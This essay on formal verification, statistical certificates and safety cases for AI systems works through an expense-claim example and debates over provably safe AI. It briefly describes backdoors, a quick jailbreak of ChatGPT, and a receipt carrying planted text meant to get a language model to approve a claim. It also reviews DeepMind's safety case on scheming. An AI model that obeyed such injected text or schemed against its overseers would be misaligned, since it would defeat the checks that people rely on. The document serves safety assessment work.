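| 7 | Everything that people might want, in every context |

Several kinds of specification already in use or being tested range from level 2 to level 4. A language model that grades answers for harmfulness is roughly at level 2, the 500-euro cap is at level 3, and a specification network that defines a stop sign is at level 4.

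Dalrymple and colleagues explain why it is hard to reach a higher level of assurance for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to determine what an opaque network believes.

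A single system can combine rigorous models of its sensors with weaker models of people. A guarantee about harm to people would then be only as reliable as the weaker models.

### Why testing does not satisfy them

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI development with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. They think AI developers still rely too much on trial and error. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone who tampers with a model can also hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger.

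They also expect powerful AI systems to change the world they act in, so tests on past inputs would soon be out of date. This is probably their best argument against relying on sampling alone. The bridge example is a less convincing argument for formal proof, because engineers made bridges safer with calculations, safety margins and tests of materials.

They overstate what a test can show when they write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. At 95 percent confidence, such a run shows only that the car fails fewer than about three times per million miles.

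### Whether any world model is accurate enough

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that nobody will obtain strong proofs about what AI systems do in the physical world. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of their behaviour over short periods.

Omohundro replies that physicists already have a complete theory of the forces and particles that matter in everyday life. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

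Their main answer is that the guarantee can include the uncertainty of the model. Suppose the verifier proves that a system is safe for n steps according to the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system is then safe in reality with probability

$$P(\text{safe}) \ge (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

This formula gives Dickson some support. If the chlorine controller acts once a second and ε is 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of safety is 70 percent after an hour and 0.02 percent after a day. To guarantee 99.9 percent for a day, ε would have to be about 1 in 86 million. To establish that by observation with 95 percent confidence, engineers would need about 260 million independent comparisons between model and reality without an error, which would take eight years at one comparison a second.

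These numbers are pessimistic, because most errors in the model would do no harm. Engineers could also make comparisons at many waterworks at once and reuse the model for later controllers. The bigger problem is that ε may change when the AI takes over. If an AI searches for the cheapest plan that is safe according to the model, it will tend to find plans whose risks the model underestimates. An ε measured under human operators wouldn't apply to those plans.

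Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest handling uncertainty by listing what might happen without assigning probabilities. The verifier must then prove safety for everything on the list. The proof about the car in a crosswind treated the wind this way, allowing any change up to a fixed limit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest doing the same for human behaviour, but it is harder to set limits on what people might do. If the model allows a pedestrian to sprint in any direction at any moment, hardly any moving car nearby can be proved safe. If it rules out sprints, the proof doesn't cover a child who runs after a ball.

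Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system must plan very reliably to threaten humanity, so if such systems are possible, accurate world models must be possible too. But the AI's knowledge could be spread over billions of weights, in a form that nobody can audit or use in a proof. They themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. An AI system can also do serious damage by accident, without a reliable plan.

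Their last reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds objects that the developer still has to convince people that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues have the stronger argument when people can read the world model. An engineer who knows the town's pipes can dispute a written assumption about them. If the world model is a black box, as at level 1, its assumptions are no more explicit than those of the AI system it is meant to check.

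### What a DNA synthesiser should refuse to make

The most concrete version of this dispute is about machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) discusses a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a deadly virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Tegmark and Omohundro claim that provably safe infrastructure could stop the attack at every stage. For instance, an AI system for biochemical design would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans.

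Hatfield-Dodds says this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists still can't account for much of the genetic material in the human body, and predicting what a new sequence does would also require quantum chemistry far beyond what is possible today.

Omohundro has since explained that he and Tegmark never meant a machine to judge which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would list the allowed sequences, and the synthesiser would provably make nothing else. A commenter on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* likewise accuses Dickson of attacking a stronger claim than the one proposed, and quotes a narrower proposal for "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". But "provably safe for humans" is a much stronger property than either of these, so the critics didn't invent the claim they attacked.

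The narrower property is simple. If L is the list of allowed sequences, then

$$\text{the machine makes } s \;\Rightarrow\; s \in L.$$

Software engineers could prove this about the machine's control program without knowing any biology, because the program only has to compare strings of letters. Writing the list does require biology, and the type of list determines how the protection fails. A list of allowed sequences blocks every new sequence until the board approves it, so researchers have to wait. A list of forbidden pathogens interferes less with research but misses a pathogen that an AI system has just designed.

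Either way, an attacker might order fragments that the machine accepts and join them elsewhere. The attacker could also open the machine and replace its controller, or use an older machine without the check. Omohundro wants tamper-resistant hardware for this reason, and he expects a difficult period while older equipment is still in use.

The narrow property is worth having because it would stop an AI system or a criminal from simply ordering a known pathogen from that machine. But its defenders have answered Dickson by dropping the claim that they can prove the DNA is harmless, so his objection to proofs about harm in general still stands.

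### What a capable attacker looks for

Omohundro argues that a complex system without a proof is very likely unsafe, because powerful AI systems will find and exploit every weakness in it. He doesn't think proof makes safety easy, but he does think any defence that works against such systems has to include formal proof.

Proof has an advantage over testing, which can only cover attacks that somebody has thought of. As *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* explains, a proof can rule out attacks without anyone having to anticipate them. For example, a proof that a program never writes outside its own memory rules out every attack that relies on such a write, including those nobody has invented yet.

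A proof protects a system only against attacks its specification covers, and a capable attacker will also look for others. Suppose developers prove that a login program accepts only the correct password. If the program compares the password letter by letter and stops at the first mistake, a guess with more correct letters at the start takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who measures these times can work out the password one letter at a time. The proof is still valid because the specification didn't cover timing.

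Proving that a program won't harm other systems is even harder. A program could send a series of ordinary requests that happen to crash a stranger's database through an undiscovered bug. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might reach.

Omohundro claims only that proof is necessary, so none of this refutes him. But it does mean a buyer can't infer from a proof that a system will withstand a capable attacker.

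Omohundro would also like people to use powerful AI mainly as a solver, which takes a formal problem and returns a solution with a proof. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that this would last. He argues that software with explicit specifications won't match machine learning at what it does best, so people will keep using the less constrained systems. A user could also turn the solver into an agent by repeatedly asking it which commands a robot should carry out next and running the answers. A gatekeeper on the robot could check each command, but only if the robot's owner installs one.

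### Proof as one layer of defence

Between these positions, some researchers treat proof as one layer of defence among several. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* argues that a proof connects a program to its specification, but not the specification to the world. Security as a whole therefore still has holes, even if one module has none. On this view, proofs are most useful for the software and hardware around the models, which engineers can specify much more precisely than harm. The essay gives the example of a researcher on AI control, the study of how to contain models that may be hostile. This researcher's plans depended heavily on SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote computers, and the researcher asked the essay's author to make sure that it wasn't broken.

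Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most projects. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. After adding one feature, its developers needed about a person-year to verify the kernel again. According to *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025), even engineers who work on medical devices and aircraft rarely use formal methods.

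Donaldson spent a decade mainly on fuzzing, which tests programs with random inputs, because he had struggled to make formal methods work on large systems. He reports that the AI models of late 2025 were a sudden, large improvement. With their help, he quickly completed a sizeable proof in Lean, a proof assistant he had never used before. An AI system's mistakes waste time, but a sound checker rejects invalid proofs. Models are also getting better at repairing proofs after the code changes, which could save much of that person-year.

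In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a single specialist reports using ordinary consumer AI subscriptions to build a verified system in five weeks, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The results are self-reported, and the specialist doesn't claim that other people could do the same.

Checking the specification becomes more important as proofs become easier to produce. In the case studies of *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026), AI agents were good at proving individual steps once experts had set the overall structure, but unreliable at designing that structure. They could silently change the numerical meaning of a problem or weaken the theorem they had to prove. The biggest improvement came when experts wrote down exactly what the symbols meant and what the program could assume.

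AI assistance doesn't make the behaviour of a large network much easier to prove either. Donaldson doubts that it fundamentally changes the limits of automatic verification, since a clever model can't reduce the number of states a verifier has to cover. *AutoAssumption* (2026) describes a similar limit for software that runs language models. A proof can show that one memory-management method uses less memory than another, but developers can only measure the quality of the model's answers with benchmarks, because it depends on statistics of the data that nobody fully understands.

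### From world models to infrastructure

Dalrymple was at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) when the 2024 paper appeared. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme issued a call for cybersecurity work in May 2026. As Donaldson describes it, funded teams must build security-critical components that are ready for real use and have machine-checked proofs of their key properties. AI is supposed to make this affordable, on the principle that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". A team can meet these requirements without modelling human behaviour or defining harm, so the call is much closer to the middle position than to the 2024 paper's larger ambitions.

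Donaldson's own project, Keystone, is one of those funded. His team at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland wants to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. A fault could expose one customer's data to another or cut off a service many people depend on.

The specification is unusually clear because a transformer's output for the next token is a fixed mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. Fast serving software takes shortcuts, such as reusing earlier calculations when two prompts begin the same way, and the team wants to prove that it still computes the same function. A proof would help an assessor who needs to know that the deployed system matches the one tested. It wouldn't make the model's answers safer, because verified software would still deliver a harmful answer if the weights produced one.

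RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* applies proof to the data centre that houses the model. The design protects the model's weights from the most capable state attackers by dividing the centre into zones, with one-way hardware links and formally verified protocols between them. Operators would have to accept fixed software and limited outside connections.

How much of the effort should go into proof is a matter of judgement. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance and was not among the six most cost-effective priorities. Frameworks for what AI agents may access ranked third in importance. The experts were rating provable ways to prevent specific dangerous actions, such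 as copying data out without permission, not proofs about harm in general. The paper discloses that one author co-founded a company that could profit from more formal verification.

Dantas and colleagues found no approach for AI agents that was sound, complete and scalable while also correctly capturing the meaning of the rules and leaving the agent useful.

At a United Nations briefing on 1 July 2026, the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its preliminary report. Co-chair Maria Ressa described the report as the minimum on which all 40 panel members agreed. The other co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said there were still "no known technical guarantees that AI will follow our instructions, norms, or laws". Bengio is also an author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, so he was not dismissing the research. His statement is about AI systems following instructions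 in general, and a proof about a DNA synthesiser or a serving program doesn't contradict it. But if a vendor claims to have proved that a general-purpose model will always obey the law, an assessor should ask first for the formal definition of "the law" and then for the world model.

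## Assembling and judging a certificate

A company that wants to install the rule-based expense system needs one failure rate for the whole system, from photograph to decision. Its evidence is a proof about the rules, tests of the network that reads the receipts, and an assumption about next year's receipts.

Suppose the network reads four fields from each photograph: the total, the date, the supplier and the receipt number. A program refuses a claim if the total exceeds 500 euros, if the receipt is more than 90 days old, or if an earlier claim has the same supplier and receipt number. The property is that the system refuses every claim that meets any of these conditions. The assessor therefore samples only claims that meet at least one of them, on the kinds of receipt that staff submitted last year. Before testing, the authority has set p* = 0.01 for this property.

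| What could go wrong | Evidence | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The program approves a claim although the fields call for a refusal | Proof for every value the fields can contain | 0 |
| The network misreads the total | 4,380 receipts without an error | 0.001 |
| The network misreads the date | 4,380 receipts without an error | 0.001 |
| The network misreads the supplier | 4,380 receipts without an error | 0.001 |
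| The network misreads the receipt number | 4,380 receipts without an error | 0.001 |
| The receipt is outside the input domain | Assumption | 0.002 |
| Total | | 0.006 |

The *union bound* justifies adding up the lines. It states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities:

$$P(A_1 \text{ or } A_2 \text{ or } A_3 \text{ or } A_4) \le P(A_1) + P(A_2) + P(A_3) + P(A_4).$$

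If each of the four fields is wrong on 1 receipt in 1,000, at most 4 receipts in 1,000 contain an error, and fewer if some receipts contain several. This bound holds even if the errors aren't independent, which is useful because one smudge can spoil all four fields.

The same inequality explains the sample size. Each field's test has at most a 1.25 percent chance of giving a wrong bound, so the chance that any of the four is wrong is at most 5 percent. The readings therefore contribute at most 0.004 at 95 percent confidence. At 98.75 percent confidence per field, the clean-run formula requires about 4,380 receipts.

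The certificate passes at p* = 0.01 but would fail at 0.001, even though each field on its own meets that limit. The total is also pessimistic because it counts every receipt outside the domain and every misreading as a failure, although reading 2 March as 3 March rarely changes a decision.

### What a lower total would cost

Misreadings account for two thirds of the total. With 8,760 clean receipts per field, they would contribute 0.002 and the total would fall to 0.004. With 43,800 per field, the total would be 0.0024. If a clerk needs 30 seconds to check a field, the original test takes 146 hours and the largest takes 1,460 hours. More of this testing cannot bring the total below 0.002, the amount that comes from the assumption.

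The company can get a better figure from the original test for free. Bishop and Povyakalo (2022), in *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system*, give a bound for systems whose components have each passed separate tests without a failure:

$$\text{system failure rate} \le \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N_{\min}}.$$

To find N_min, the assessor lists every group of components whose joint failure would make the system fail, and takes the smallest total number of tests in any group. Here one wrong field is enough, so N_min is 4,380 and the bound is about 0.0007 at 95 percent confidence. The union bound gave 0.004 because it allowed for all four fields being at their limits at once, but it is far less likely that all four passed their tests by luck than that one did.

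The total is now 0.0027, and the assumption about the domain makes up three quarters of it. The union bound is still needed if any field's test contains errors, because this formula requires every test to be error-free.

The assessor could test the assumption on recent claims. If none of 2,301 claims falls outside the domain, the share outside is below 0.002 at 99 percent confidence. Five tests would then share the 5 percent allowance for error, so each field in the original calculation would also need 99 percent confidence, which requires 4,603 receipts. But the test only measures recent claims, so it would not cover claims from the new office abroad, which may open next month.

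A program that recognises unfamiliar receipts and sends them to a clerk would help more. If it catches nine in ten, this line falls to 0.0002. If it catches all of 44 randomly chosen unfamiliar receipts of one kind, we can be 99 percent confident that it misses fewer than one in ten of that kind, though it might still miss receipts of another kind.

### The same certificate for a language model

Now suppose the company gives the photograph and its written policy to a language model, which answers "approve" or "refuse".

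| Line | Rule-based system | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules applied correctly | Proof | Blank |
| Each field read correctly | 0.001 per field | Blank |
| Decision correct on last year's kinds of claim | 0.004, by addition | 0.001, from 2,995 claims without an error |
| Receipts outside the domain | 0.002, assumed | Blank |
| Version | Fingerprints of the network and program files | Blank if the vendor can change the model |
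| Total | 0.006 | Blank |

The language model has the lower number in the third line because the assessor tested its decisions directly. The assessor could test the rule-based system the same way. The language model's blank lines matter more than this difference, because they mean that no program applies the rules and so there is nothing to prove. The model can list the four fields before it answers, but its decision need not follow from them.

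The domain line is blank because claimants can put text in their receipts to influence the model. If one added "pre-approved by the finance director", a language model might simply approve the claim. The text could also confuse a field reader, but the program has no field for the director's approval and would still apply the cap to whatever total it received. Nobody knows how many claimants will try this, so an assumption of 0.002 has no basis. A company that trusts its staff could write 0.002 anyway and get a total of 0.003, but the certificate would then depend on the staff's behavior as much as the model's.

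If the policy also refuses "unreasonable" expenses, the assessor has no correct answers to check against either. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a pilot system for evaluating government tenders, in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers. It compares the new process with the old one. On 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency rate was 3.0 percent for two humans and 2.8 percent for a human and the model. The paper concludes that the new process was no worse and that a government could safely adopt it.

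This evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The difference is less than half a tender. If each tender counts as a single pass or fail, about six disagreements in 200 leave an upper bound on the disagreement rate above 5 percent at 95 percent confidence, which fails to meet the limit Lee and colleagues set. The reviewers can also agree on the wrong supplier, for example if both favour polished writing.

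### Joining proofs, bounds and judgement

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, such as "this system wrongly approves at most 6 in 1,000 of the claims it should refuse". The argument divides the main claim into smaller ones and explains why they together imply it, as the union bound does here. Each smaller claim needs evidence.

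Expert judgement fills the gaps that proofs and tests leave. For the expense system, a lawyer has to judge whether the three rules match the company's policy, and someone who knows the business has to defend the 0.002. Lee and colleagues list what to check for each kind of evidence:

| Evidence | What an assessor should check |
|---|---|
| Formal proof | The tool is sound, and the model it verified matches the deployed system |
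| Tests | The inputs are representative, the coverage is adequate and others can repeat the test |
| Comparison with another system | Both did the same task, and the difference is statistically significant |
| Risk model | The assumptions are visible, and the results fit observed data |
| Expert judgement | The experts have varied backgrounds and give reasons, and the record shows where they disagree |
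| Records from use | They are recent and authentic, and identify the version |

The certificate's 95 percent confidence accounts only for sampling error. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) uses an example from nuclear software in which an analyst claims a failure rate at a stated confidence, then doubts whether the test's assumptions hold. It recommends arguing separately about chance and about gaps in knowledge. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also lets such doubts change the confidence in a claim. If the assessor estimates a 3 percent chance that the clerks misread the same receipts as the network, adding the 5 percent sampling risk gives a combined doubt of at most 8 percent, by the union bound. Because this sum mixes a personal judgement with a calculated probability, the certificate should show both numbers.

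*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds doubts about the environment, which the developer doesn't control, and suggests managing these doubts by monitoring the system in use.

Developers of large models write safety cases too. In one, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing that case, as they report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They could not tell whether the case covered only the model or also its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" extended to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose a definition.

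They also challenged its premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had inferred from this premise that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. In 2024, one faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers, which shows that a very harmful change can get through ordinary controls without any stealth. Because the outage was an accident, it is weak evidence about whether overseers would notice deliberate sabotage.

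Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, although it was unclear whether DeepMind had used it for one. They recommend that reviewers write *counter-cases*, which are evidence-based arguments that the safety case doesn't justify deployment. They also advise reviewers to decide which parts of the safety case are weakest before reading the developer's assessment. A reviewer writing a counter-case for the expense system could start with the supplier whose totals have a wide gap after the thousands, and ask whether the clerks who graded the test also misread those totals.

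### Questions for the vendor

An assessor can ask the following questions in order and stop at the first bad answer. If nobody knows which version the vendor tested, for example, the sample size doesn't matter.

1. Which version does the certificate cover? The answer should identify the exact network and program files, along with any prompts, tools and filters. "The model at our usual web address" should fail, because the vendor can replace that model overnight.

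2. Which input domain does it cover? "Typical business receipts" should fail. To test a more precise description, the assessor can give two clerks the same 100 receipts and ask each of them which ones it covers. If they often disagree, nobody will be able to tell when the system has left its domain.

3. Who chose the distribution? Ideally, the assessor drew the claims at random from the company's records. The certificate should fail if the vendor generated realistic receipts and can't show that they resemble real ones in the ways that affect the network. As Bensalem and colleagues point out about simulated images, looking photo-realistic doesn't make them real.

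4. Who graded the outputs? "Clerks confirmed the network's readings" should fail if they saw those readings first, since people easily accept a plausible number on a screen. The clerks should type in what they see on the receipt before the program shows them the network's answer.

5. How many attempts did the vendor make? "We only kept the final run" should fail. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future, given its test record and an assessor's limited prior beliefs. This probability falls with every failure on the record. A vendor who fixes a fault and restarts the count removes those failures from view, so the certificate should list them.

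6. Which assumptions did anyone test? "The samples were independent" should fail if nobody recorded which business trip each receipt came from, because the assessor then can't check. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect on the result.

7. What detects a departure from the domain? "We review the system every year" should fail, since a new kind of receipt could go unnoticed for months. Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that groups the network's past decisions by similarity. It accepts a new decision if it resembles a group of correct ones and rejects it if it resembles a group of errors. They would also estimate how often future inputs will fall into a known group, which is what the domain line of the certificate needs. They have not yet worked out how to combine these estimates into one guarantee.

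### When a certificate stops being valid

A certificate should have an expiry date and a list of changes that end it earlier. Levy and Perl require a new certificate after any material update to the system or change in its domain. How much work this takes depends on the design:

| Change | Rule-based system | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor retrains the network | Repeat the reading tests; the proof about the rules still holds | Repeat the whole test |
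| The company lowers the cap to 400 euros and edits the rule or prompt | Prove the new rule; sample again, because the rules now refuse claims between 400 and 500 euros | Repeat the whole test |
| The vendor adds a currency converter | Prove the new program and test the converter | Repeat the whole test |
| An office abroad starts using the system | Repeat the reading tests on the new mix of receipts; the proof still holds | Repeat the whole test on the new mix |

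For black-box re-testing, Levy and Perl would sample the updated system again and compare the result with the same p*. The inputs have to be fresh because the vendor may have trained the new version on the old test. The test is the same size whether the vendor changed one word of a prompt or the entire model. Re-testing a language model after monthly updates would take about 36,000 claims a year. A company with 40,000 such claims a year would use nearly all of them.

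Vendors will want a shorter test for small updates. Lee and colleagues describe one pattern in which the developer shows that the new version has no statistically significant loss of safety compared with the old one. On its own, this test is too easy to pass. If the old version made no errors on 3,000 claims and the new one makes none on 200, there is no significant difference, but the new results alone rule out only failure rates above about 1.5 percent.

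*Conservative Bayesian inference*, the method Salako and Muhammad extend, is a more careful way to reuse old results. It uses the least favourable prior belief that fits what the assessor is willing to state. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes its use when there is evidence that a system will be "no worse" in a new situation than in an old one.

Suppose the assessor is 90 percent sure that the new version's failure rate is still at most 0.001. About 750 clean claims would then give 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most 0.002, half as many as a test from scratch would need. However, no number of clean claims would raise the guaranteed confidence that the rate is at most 0.001 above 90 percent, because in the worst case the remaining 10 percent of the assessor's belief is on rates just above 0.001, which no test can distinguish from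 0.001. The assessor also needs a good reason for the 90 percent, and there may not be one after retraining.

Renewing a proof doesn't use up any claims and has no α. Unlike black-box re-testing, it requires access to the program, and the work depends on what changed. Renewing a proof after changing 500 to 400 in one rule is trivial, but re-verifying the seL4 kernel after one new feature took about a person-year. If the proof is about a network's weights, retraining changes them all, so the verifier has to start again and may return "unknown" for a property it proved last time.

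Changes in use are easier to miss than new versions because they can happen without a release. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10 percent linked safety claims to monitoring and management decisions after deployment. The clerks' monthly check of the expense system could cover 250 randomly chosen refusable claims. If the system's failure rate rose to 2 percent, twice p*, the clerks would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure in the first month.
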